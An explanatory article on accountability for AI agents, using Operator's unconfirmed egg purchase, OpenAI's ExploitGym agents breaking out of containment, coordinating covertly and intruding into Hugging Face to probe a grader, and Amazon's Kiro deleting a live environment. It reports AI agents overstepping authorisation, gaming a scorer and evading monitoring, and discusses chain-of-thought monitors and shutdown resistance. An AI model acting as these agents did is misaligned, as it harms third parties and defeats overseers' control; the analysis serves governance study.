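# Accountability for AI agents: who authorised them, who supervised them and who could have stopped them

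## What does it mean to answer for an AI agent's actions?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and leaves the next step to its reader, an agent can search the web, fill in a form, change a file or pay a bill, and then choose its next step based on the result. There is no agreed definition, but Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists common features in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). These are some independent planning, decision-making and action, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. Most current agents combine a language model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and checks. Accountability for agents concerns which of the people and organisations behind an agent must explain what it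 did, to whom, and what may happen to them if the explanation is poor.

A case from February 2025 illustrates most of the difficulties. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, was trying out Operator, OpenAI's first agent, which worked through its own web browser. In a column that the NZ Herald also ran, Fowler described asking it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services, which also gave it access to the credit cards he had saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but that site had a $20 minimum order, so it tried Instacart. Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, his phone showed a card payment of $31.43 for a dozen eggs priced at $13.19, plus fees and a tip, though he had asked only for a price. Operator was supposed to get the user's confirmation before any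 purchase, but it had not done so, and OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake.

### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament, an employer or a professional tribunal, or an informal one such as a journalist. People often use "accountability" more loosely, as praise for good conduct, but Bovens wanted a narrower meaning so that an observer could establish whether accountability was present.

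The word "may" means that consequences must be possible but need not occur. For Bovens, this possibility distinguishes an actor who must answer from one who merely provides information. The consequences can include fines, damages or a ruined reputation. An ombudsman with no power to punish still counts as a forum, because others can act on the findings.

This definition excludes transparency and control, which are often mistaken for accountability. A company that publishes its agent's logs has given a forum useful material, but it has not yet faced anyone's questions. Control is broader than accountability and includes every order, permission or budget that steers conduct in advance. Operator's confirmation prompt was a control, whereas accountability means having to explain to someone why the prompt never appeared. In Fowler's case, the forum was Fowler himself, and the consequence was some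 embarrassment in a national newspaper. A customer without a newspaper column would have needed another forum, perhaps the card issuer or a small-claims court.

Accountability also differs from causing a harm, from moral blame and from legal liability, although all four can apply to the same party. Operator's clicks caused the purchase, but that does not settle who should explain it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg and ties blame to causation plus some fault in what the person did. Liability is a legal duty to pay, or exposure to punishment, and a company can owe a refund even though none of its staff did anything wrong. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, focusing only on who must pay overlooks much that is useful in the idea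 of responsibility, including answerability.

Cooper and colleagues connect blame to Bovens's scheme by arguing that someone who is to blame for a harm almost always belongs among the actors who must answer for it, and that someone who suffered the harm almost always deserves to be part of the forum.

### The parties

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt by OpenAI to sort out who is responsible for an agent, names three main parties: the model developer, the system deployer and the user. In its example, which resembles the later case of Fowler's eggs, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have blocked any action without explicit approval,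 and the user could have declined to give purchasing power to a system with known faults. Even the airline could have required a human's consent. Because each of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others.

The airline does not fit the three-party scheme, and neither does a person whose job is to watch. A fuller list has six roles.

| Party | Role | In the egg order |
|---|---|---|
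| Developer | Trains the model behind the agent | OpenAI |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work and sets its tools and limits | OpenAI |
| User | Gives the agent its task | Fowler |
| Supervisor | Has the assignment to watch the agent and intervene | Nobody |
| Host or tool provider | Runs the service or system through which the agent acts | Instacart |
| Injured party | Bears the harm | Fowler |

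One party can hold several roles, as OpenAI and Fowler both did, and several parties can share one. Shavit and colleagues chose not to cover how to split duties within a shared role, and they also declined to fix shares of responsibility in advance. For example, more responsibility may fall on the doctor who uses a diagnostic agent deployed by a hospital, but more may fall on the company if it sells the same agent to consumers as an app.

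Commercial practice has since added more roles. IMDA now separates the model developer, the platform provider, the tool provider, the firm that builds the application, the deployer and the end user, while holding that the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, remain accountable. A single organisation can divide responsibility further, as PwC Singapore described to IMDA for a system of three agents that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for whether the use is appropriate and whether human oversight exists. A risk team advises on controls, an in-house engineering group answers for design and monitoring, and the staff who use a draft must check it before anyone relies on it. This arrangement gives a forum somebody to call to account, but the description is the firm's own and does not show how well the arrangement works when a bad report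 gets out.

### Four questions and four conditions

Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person, company or other legal body should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. Otherwise nobody has a reason to prevent the next one. This principle does not identify the accountable party, so a forum needs to ask who authorised the agent, who built it, who was meant to supervise it and who could have halted it.

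A name in reply to any of these is only a start. Before a forum can fairly demand that a party answer for the harm, four things should be true of that party:

- **Knowledge.** The party knew, or should have known, what the agent was doing or was liable to do.
- **Ability.** It had some practical means of changing the outcome.
- **Authority.** It had the recognised right to take the decision in question.
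- **Duty.** A law, a contract, a job or a promise obliged it to act.

The first two are old conditions of moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we tend to excuse people who could not have known that harm would follow, and it makes no sense to blame someone who could not have avoided it. The other two come from how organisations work. In Bovens's account, the actor has an obligation, and courts judge public bodies by the responsibilities that the law has formally given them. IMDA's rule of thumb on authority is that users should not give an agent wider permissions than they hold themselves. A party that fails one of the conditions, such as an engineer who only holds the logs, may still owe a forum information, but judgement and consequences require all four.

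In the egg example, Fowler authorised Operator and had the right to spend his own money. He asked it to find eggs, but the logins he supplied also let it buy them. He says he did not think about the saved cards at the time, so the case against him is weak on the question of what he knew.

OpenAI built and deployed the agent, and had both the ability and the authority to change the model, the harness and the confirmation rule. The confirmation rule is good evidence that OpenAI had a duty, because a company that says its agent will ask before buying invites users to rely on that. It is harder to establish what OpenAI knew beforehand. The company told Fowler that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". By then it plainly knew of more than one failure, but we can't tell from the statement when it found out.

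Nobody had a duty to supervise the purchase. On highly sensitive sites, such as banks, Operator stopped working unless the user watched the browser window. For ordinary purchases, OpenAI's design relied on the confirmation prompt, and Fowler broke no rule by leaving the room. He had the authority to halt the order but learned of the purchase only after the payment. Instacart could have refused the order, but nothing in Fowler's column suggests the company knew that software was placing it. OpenAI comes closest to meeting all four conditions.

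According to AARP, the American organisation for older people, OpenAI's later agent also has to ask permission before a purchase, and the user can interrupt it and take over the browser at any time. An interrupt button lets the user stop the agent, but the user has to be watching the screen to know when to press it.

### Many hands, and the computer that gets the blame

The egg order is an easy case because a single company trained the model, ran the agent and wrote the safeguard. Usually more people are involved, which creates what Bovens and others call the problem of many hands: so many people contributed to an outcome that a forum cannot tell from outside who should answer for which part. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in a 1996 essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, and returned to it in the 2022 paper she wrote with Cooper and others. She found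 many hands at four levels: no one person in a company decides everything about its software, separate groups write separate parts, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail as well as code. Machine learning adds the people who choose the data, train the model and select which version to release, often starting from a model that another company trained. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing a harm through these contributions as a technical problem that people can address.

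Bovens lists four ways for a forum to assign responsibility for an organisation's conduct. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account, without looking for responsible individuals. It can start with the person at the top and work down the chain of command. It can pick any member to answer for everyone, which is quick but mostly unjust. Or it can judge each person by what they contributed. He thinks the last is the most morally adequate, but it is also the most demanding, because someone has to establish what each person did. For an AI agent, that requires records of who launched it, what permissions it was given and who supervised it.

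Nissenbaum named three more barriers, including the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault. Cooper and colleagues see this habit growing stronger with machine learning, where some rate of error really is normal. OpenAI's use of "occasionally" shows how easily people describe errors this way. Another barrier is ownership without liability, in which a company owns the software but disclaims responsibility for harm in its terms of service.

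Nissenbaum's remaining barrier is the computer as scapegoat. Once people have found one explanation for an error, they stop looking for others, and the computer is the easiest one to find. She compared this with blaming a shooting on the bullet, which helped cause the death but had no intentions. People blamed computers before there were AI agents. When Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science undergraduates, 83% attributed decision-making or intentions to computers, and 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. That 21% is about six students, so it is weak evidence about people in general, but these students were learning how computers work. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, also has an entry for Fowler's eggs. Its list of alleged developers and deployers includes software (Operator and GPT-4) as well as companies (OpenAI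 and Instacart).

The word "autonomous" makes matters worse because it has two meanings. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers after Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral law. Blaming a failure on an agent's "autonomous behaviour" treats a system that is autonomous in the engineers' sense as if it were autonomous in the philosophers' sense. It also draws attention away from the people who set the permissions, designed the training and approved the deployment. Medsker and Virmani concede that no individual fully controls the results of those choices, which is why some writers think that nobody may be responsible for certain harms. But a person can still answer for granting a permission, even if they did not foresee every use of it.

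### Why the agent cannot answer for itself

Suppose Fowler had sent a human assistant to look up egg prices, and the assistant had bought the eggs. Fowler could have asked for an explanation and, if it was bad enough, found another assistant. The assistant would have known this before buying them. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that institutions can trust human operators with authority partly because misusing it can damage the operators' own future, and that prospect influences their decisions. An AI agent has no career or professional standing to lose. The people running it can retrain it, narrow its tools or shut it down, but these are repairs to a component. The institutional consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

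An AI agent can meet part of Bovens's definition, because it can produce an account of its conduct and a forum can question it. The account may be wrong, as when Operator misreported the total for the eggs as $19.68. IMDA also cautions that the reasoning a model displays may not faithfully explain what it did. Even an agent that gave a perfect account would have no stake in the forum's verdict.

Agents must predict consequences in order to plan, but DeBardeleben argues that prediction is a skill, and that a skilled agent may foresee that a shortcut will hide a problem and still take it if its task rewards finishing. Future systems might come to care about their own continuation, and then penalties could deter them. DeBardeleben allows this possibility but doubts that anyone should want it, since a system with something to lose also has a reason to resist shutdown and conceal its faults. Kolt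 (2026) raises a related doubt in *Governing AI Agents*, drawing on the law and economics of delegation. Incentives, monitoring and enforcement are the usual ways to manage a human agent, but they may not work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

A harder objection is that none of this matters, because regulators and courts could hold the company that makes or uses an agent to account, as they do with autopilots. DeBardeleben accepts most of this. But while liability gives a company a reason to be careful, it affects the agent only through what the company builds beforehand: narrow permissions, a second check on risky actions, a way to stop the agent and a record of what it did. Without those controls, liability determines who pays for the eggs but doesn't prevent the order. The argument relies on human deterrence, which DeBardeleben admits is often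 weak, so in practice the contrast with employees is one of degree. The argument still rightly puts the burden on the company to build those controls.

Fowler wrote that he had met "a rogue computer", and the phrase returned in July 2026 with a larger incident, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. DeBardeleben rejects the phrase. On the available evidence, the agents were still pursuing their assigned objective after the containment that OpenAI relied on had failed. OpenAI had chosen both the objective and the containment, and a forum can ask it about those choices.

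## Who could have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face?

Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to leave their test environment and attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In a technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI called the July break-in the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and used an account on another service, which OpenAI has not named.

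On the same day, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

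The agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so it could have stopped them at any time by ending the tests. No person could have followed 1,200 agents step by step, but ending the tests did not require that. The answer depends on who at the company knew enough to end them, and whether those people had the authority to do so.

### Who approved the test

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI runs tests like this before releasing a model, to decide which safeguards it will need. Two models took part: GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI also offers to customers, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage. Only a few OpenAI staff used it, and they had trained it to be highly persistent. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved,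 some of which may be impossible. Almost all the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

OpenAI switched off its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. That was sensible, since a test with the filters on would partly measure the filters. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviews of risky actions that OpenAI provides in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a public summary of the technical report, acknowledges that the company did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests either. These monitors read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct, and OpenAI already used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. The need to measure full capability does not explain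 their absence, because a monitor that only watches and alerts staff does not limit what the model can do.

OpenAI describes the testing as routine and attributes these choices to the company, without naming a person or committee that approved them. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted in Business Standard, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in to say that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the two employees, the company added no security measures.

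*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same investigation, reports that employees said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. They said the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has channels for raising them.

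The Times saw the emails, so the warning is well supported, but the account of what followed comes from unnamed employees. As reported, the emails were about the testing of new models in general, so they gave nobody a reason to halt a particular run in July. But an executive who has heard that tests are poorly monitored should not be surprised that nobody was watching one of them. The emails therefore bear mainly on who authorised the test under those conditions.

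### Late May and 27 June

The agents began misusing OpenAI's systems during training, before the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI's test and training environments relied on a shared internal service for installing software. By the middle of May, agents working on separate tasks were using that service as a message board, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet, which OpenAI had blocked. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also found instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not identified the team or said how the team responded.

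So a team at OpenAI knew about both problems more than six weeks before the break-in, but it is unclear whether that team could have stopped a training run or could only report what it saw. OpenAI started training the persistent research model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference. That model had access to the same service and to the messages that earlier models had left there. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and for communicating in unapproved ways. Because nobody acted on the May observation, the company trained a new model in an environment that it had reason to think was leaking.

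On 27 June, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, whose agents were using the software service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call response staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". By that time the agents had held administrator rights over the service for at least several hours, but according to OpenAI's chronology, responders found evidence of this only on 5 July.

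News reports worded the decision differently. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), wrote that on-call staff "determined" that the run could continue, and The Next Web, in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that they "decided" it. The difference matters because if the on-call staff decided, they had the authority to stop the run and chose not to use it, but if they only advised, someone else had that authority and should explain the outcome. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause a run, which suggests that its staff did not have a clear answer in June.

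The responders had discovered agents moving through OpenAI's network and communicating when they should have been isolated. Neither was part of the exercise, in which the agents' assignment was to attack a practice target. There were still some reasons for the advice. Agents are supposed to hack in ExploitGym, so an alert about hacking could look like a sign that the test was working. The responders had also found that the source was inside the company. OpenAI has not published their reasons, so an outsider can't tell whether they considered that the agents had gone beyond the exercise and judged it harmless, or mistook the activity for normal test behaviour.

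It is also uncertain how much a stop on 27 June would have achieved. It would have ended one run, but the model would have kept the habits it had learned, and OpenAI could have started another run the next day. The main benefit would have been to make someone decide whether it was safe to begin again, a decision that came up anyway ten days later.

### The restart on 7 July

Late on 4 July, the agents produced so much traffic that the software service went down. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, and this time the responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days they fixed the flaw, rebuilt the service and tightened the limits on what agents could do with it. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the software's maker. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7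 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent was on the internet again.

Restarting the tests is the hardest to defend of the decisions made before the break-in. The responders evidently knew that agents were involved, because they had restricted the agents' access as part of the repair. That also showed they had the means and the authority to cut agents off. The tests were already down, so someone only had to keep them down until the company understood why agents in a supposedly closed environment had taken over a system outside it. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart or what that person had to check first.

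The repair would have been a sensible response to an ordinary intruder who had used that one flaw, but it did not address the agents' tendency to look for another when they got stuck on a task. The agents that reached Hugging Face used a different flaw in the same service, one that OpenAI did not know about.

### Why the response leaders did not know

According to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to the July incident. The company says this is because agents can misbehave in ways that fit neither the usual safety categories nor the usual security ones, so recognising the problem may take specialists from several teams. For example, researchers who study models might see a note from one agent to another as a curious result, while security staff might see a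 strange administrator account as a break-in. Someone who saw both would have realised that the models were cooperating to get out.

But separate teams can't be the whole explanation, because the people who identified the message board on 27 June were responding to a security alert. Eight days later, the leaders of the security response apparently did not know it existed. Either the on-call staff closed the matter without passing on what they had found, or they passed it on without conveying its importance. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its processes worked, and it has not published any record of what the on-call staff handed over. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board, the most visible sign of the problem, just as the leaders took charge.

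The leaders of the July response therefore had the ability, the authority and the duty to act, but by OpenAI's account they lacked a crucial piece of knowledge. That is only a partial excuse, because a party can also answer for what it should have known, and whoever ran the response process was responsible for making sure that a finding like the one on 27 June reached the people making decisions. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its public summary, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". By writing "should have", OpenAI came close to admitting that it had a duty to act sooner, and not only the ability.

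### The break-in, seen from both sides

The agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July, about three days after regaining internet access. METR found that OpenAI launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July and that many of them joined the message board, so OpenAI's continued testing was adding agents to the attack. OpenAI's chronology lists no alert at the company between 5 and 19 July. A large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but METR could not find out why, and nothing suggests that a person had noticed the attack and intervened.

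Most of this effort was unnecessary even for passing the test. According to METR, many of the agents already had the answers they needed to submit. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they had concluded that it would also check how they had obtained the answers, which OpenAI's version did not do.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI-based monitoring, shut the attacker out, replaced the stolen credentials and called in the police. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to a system of autonomous agents, based on more than 17,000 recorded events. But the company did not know which model the agents used or who was running them, so it could not ask anyone to turn them off.

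The attack happened mostly over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. OpenAI has not suggested that this affected its response, but a forum could reasonably ask whether it did, since the people on call may have had less help than usual.

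OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer", to find out whether the attacker had obtained any of OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had repaired damage that its own agents had done to an internal system. Now Hugging Face was describing an attack by a large group of agents working from short-lived test environments. This did not prove that the agents were OpenAI's, and Hugging Face thought that the attacker might be using a freely downloadable model. OpenAI still had good reason to check its own tests, which kept running for another two days.

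### A stop that took ten days

The alert that finally led responders to stop the tests came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. It concerned unusual use of internal credentials, and responders had to work out that ExploitGym agents were the cause. They began stopping the active runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took full control of a machine underneath their test environment.

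OpenAI learned of the connection with Hugging Face almost by accident. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. It had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

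By then the ExploitGym runs were over, but the models were still in use elsewhere in the company. OpenAI shut down those other uses in stages.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Blocked new ExploitGym runs and cut back the test environment's network access |
| By 23 July | Reported that all work with the research model's family had ended, and locked away the models' weights |
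| 25 July | Ended all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found another saved version from the same family, with little traffic, and shut it down |

The weights are the files that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run it. The entries for 23 July and 25 July are hard to reconcile, because if all work with the model family had ended by 23 July, there should have been no training left to stop two days later. The two statements may cover different sets of models, but OpenAI does not explain the difference. Either way, the discovery on 29 July shows that the earlier report of a shutdown was incomplete.

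Before 19 July, people at OpenAI could have stopped the agents but did not know that they should. Once they knew, they had the authority and the will to act. OpenAI says that it mobilised the whole company and that the teams reported regularly to its executives. But the responders had no complete list of where the models were running, and it took them until 29 July to find everything they had to stop.

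### Would better monitoring have prevented it?

OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by late August would have "paged our security team more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems" if it had been running in July. There is some reason to believe this. The agents often stated in their reasoning that they were exceeding their task. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" about the attack on Hugging Face, and carried on. A monitor that reads such reasoning has a good chance of flagging it, and OpenAI reports that its monitors did very well when it ran them on activity from the incident.

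But OpenAI made this judgement after its researchers had studied the incident and adjusted the monitors to catch more of the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in it. Success on the same incident does not show that the monitors would have recognised the behaviour when it was new. A fairer test would use an incident that had played no part in the adjustments. It would also count false alarms, since staff who receive many of them learn to take real ones less seriously. OpenAI gives no figure for false alarms. METR did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims.

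Even if the monitors had worked as described, an alert would only have brought the problem to somebody's attention. OpenAI had already received one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and its staff had correctly traced it to ExploitGym before advising that the run could continue. Another alert on 9 or 10 July would have helped only if the person receiving it had reacted differently. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. That rule might have made more difference in June than a better monitor, if the alert had counted as serious.

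### What OpenAI has not explained

OpenAI's chronology describes the agents' actions in detail, often to the minute, but gives much less detail about the company's staff. Two days after the report came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that it contains essentially no reasoning by OpenAI's employees. The public knows that somebody advised against a stop on 27 June and that tests resumed on 7 July, but not who made the final decision in either case, or why.

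OpenAI has good reasons not to publish the names of its on-call engineers. It would be easy to blame someone who made a poor judgement on a Saturday, perhaps without clear rules, for a test that others had designed and approved. But the company could describe the roles involved and the reasons people gave at the time without naming anyone junior. Its executives have not provided these details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Brockman dodged journalists' questions on 23 July, saying that the investigation was still under way. OpenAI said that its Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, was overseeing the review. The committee may have received a fuller account than the public has.

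Some of the people who could help to supply such an account no longer work at OpenAI. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information, without linking the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said that the company had told him verbally that he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations, so outsiders can't judge between the two accounts. In a joint letter, the three wrote that OpenAI's handling of the matter was making current employees afraid to speak up. If they are right, staff who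 notice something like the message board will be less likely to report it.

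## Who authorised the agent, and how far did its authority reach?

OpenAI authorised its agents to take the ExploitGym test, but nobody there authorised them to enter Hugging Face's systems. The agents obtained credentials for those systems, and the credentials worked until Hugging Face replaced them. A server that checks a credential can't detect whether anyone meant the holder to have it. A computer can therefore treat an agent as authorised even when no person agreed to what the agent is doing.

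### Approval, permission and instruction

"Authorisation" can mean at least three things. Approval to deploy is an organisation's decision that its staff or customers may use an agent for some purpose. Technical permission is whatever the agent's credentials (its passwords, keys and access tokens) allow it to do on other systems. An instruction is what a user asks the agent to do on a particular occasion. Different people often give these at different times. A security team might approve an agent in March, an administrator might set up its account in April, and a user might give it a task in June, without any of them knowing what the others intended.

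In Fowler's egg order, OpenAI had approved Operator for shopping and the saved cards gave it technical permission to pay, but Fowler had instructed it only to find a price. The reverse can also happen, as when an employee asks an agent to summarise a payroll file that the agent's account cannot open. That is usually harmless, because the agent cannot read the file. The danger comes when permission is wider than the approval or the instruction, because permission is normally the only one of the three that a computer checks.

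### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The Financial Times reported the resulting outage two months later, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises its report. Four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a service for 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, though AWS would normally require it. A senior employee described this outage and a second one, which involved another Amazon AI tool, as "small but entirely foreseeable".

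Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption was brief and limited to one region, that it affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It denied that a second event had affected AWS. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action.

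User error and AI could both have contributed, although Amazon presents them as alternatives. Amazon says an engineer had more access than the company intended, and the newspaper reports that Kiro worked with that engineer's access. Amazon is right that a misconfigured role can cause damage with any tool, but excess access is riskier with an agent than with an ordinary script. A script deletes only what its author wrote it to delete, whereas an agent chooses its own steps and may use access that its operator had forgotten about.

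By default, Kiro asks for approval before it acts. If it asked before it deleted the environment, somebody approved the deletion. If it did not ask, either somebody had changed the default or the default had failed. Amazon has not made clear which of these happened, so an outsider can't tell whether the engineer made a bad decision or was never asked.

AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. A second check is a sensible response to user error, although The Decoder finds the change hard to reconcile with the claim of user error. The change also shows that AWS could have required peer review earlier, so the engineer should not be held solely accountable.

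A similar dispute followed in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference was removed before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause. People inside Amazon had therefore written down a different explanation from the one the company gave in public, though their draft may have been wrong.

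### How delegation works

AWS could have given Kiro its own account, with only the access its task required. Delegation, the grant of authority to an agent to act for a person or organisation, works best when it begins this way. A person can delegate only authority they already hold. The agent then needs a separate identity, so that other systems can distinguish its requests from that person's.

The grant also needs a scope that sets which actions the agent may take, which resources it may use, how much it may spend and how long it has. For example, the agent might be authorised to buy office supplies from three named suppliers, up to $5,000, until Friday. An instruction to "handle the office supplies" leaves out most of these limits. An expiry date ends the grant without anyone having to remember to revoke it. Someone can also revoke it earlier, for example if the employee changes jobs or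 the agent starts behaving oddly.

An agent can keep running after its authority ends. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) separates the mandate, the revocable authority to act for someone, from ownership, which includes the power to keep an agent running or shut it down. The two can belong to different parties. When a vendor operates an agent for a customer, the customer can withdraw the mandate, but the vendor has to switch the agent off. Until then, the agent may still be running without anyone's authority, and whether it can do harm depends on whether its credentials still work.

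An agent may also hand part of its task to another agent, called a sub-agent. Ferreira distinguishes the delegator, who assigns a task, from the principal, for whom the agent does the work and to whom it remains answerable. The sub-agent's delegator may be another piece of software, but its principal is still the person or organisation at the top of the chain, who may never have heard of the sub-agent.

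In such a chain, the set of acts that a sub-agent may perform (C) must be a subset of those its parent may perform (P), written C ⊆ P. The sub-agent can't use a supplier that is closed to its parent, spend more than its parent may spend, or go on acting after its parent's grant has expired. Because this rule applies at every link, authority can't grow as it passes down the chain.

Where money is involved, checking each link separately can miss overspending. An agent with $5,000 could give $500 each to twenty sub-agents. Each grant would be smaller than the parent's limit, but together they would allow $10,000 of spending. The payment system therefore has to charge all the sub-agents' orders to the same $5,000. Revocation also has to pass down the chain, or a sub-agent could keep buying after the employee had cancelled the parent's grant. The right to create sub-agents is a separate power,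 which the employee may withhold.

### Who authorised the $4,000 order?

Suppose a company lets an employee spend up to $50,000. The employee authorises an agent to spend up to $5,000 over a week and allows it to delegate. The agent authorises a sub-agent to spend up to $500 over a day. That same day, the sub-agent places an order for $4,000.

Nobody authorised this $4,000 order. The sub-agent that placed it had a limit of $500. The employee and the agent both had limits well above $4,000, but those limits covered only orders they placed themselves and did not raise the sub-agent's limit.

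Whether the purchasing system can check the agents' limits depends on how the company set up access. With scoped credentials, each agent has its own credential, and the system can check the limit and expiry date attached to it. With a shared password, the employee gives the agent their own login, and the agent passes it to the sub-agent. The limits of $5,000 and $500 then exist only in the agents' instructions.

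| Order placed by the sub-agent | Within its authority? | With a scoped credential | With the shared password |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 on the first day | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |
| $400 on the third day | No, the grant has expired | Refused | Accepted |
| $4,000 on the first day | No, the limit is $500 | Refused | Accepted |
| $60,000 on the first day | No | Refused | Refused |

With scoped credentials, the $4,000 order should fail. If it goes through anyway, whoever runs the purchasing system has to explain why the check did not work. The order would be authorised, however, if the first agent, whose own budget covered the amount, had issued the sub-agent a new credential for $4,000. The employee would then answer for the order without having known about it, because they had let the agent pass on its full budget.

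With the shared password, the order goes through, and the employee is in a much weaker position. The order is still outside the sub-agent's authority, but the employee gave software the means to spend $50,000 while intending it to spend $5,000. The company may share responsibility. If its purchasing system can't create a more limited login, the employee's only other choice was to do without the agent, and whoever chose that system should have foreseen that people would share passwords.

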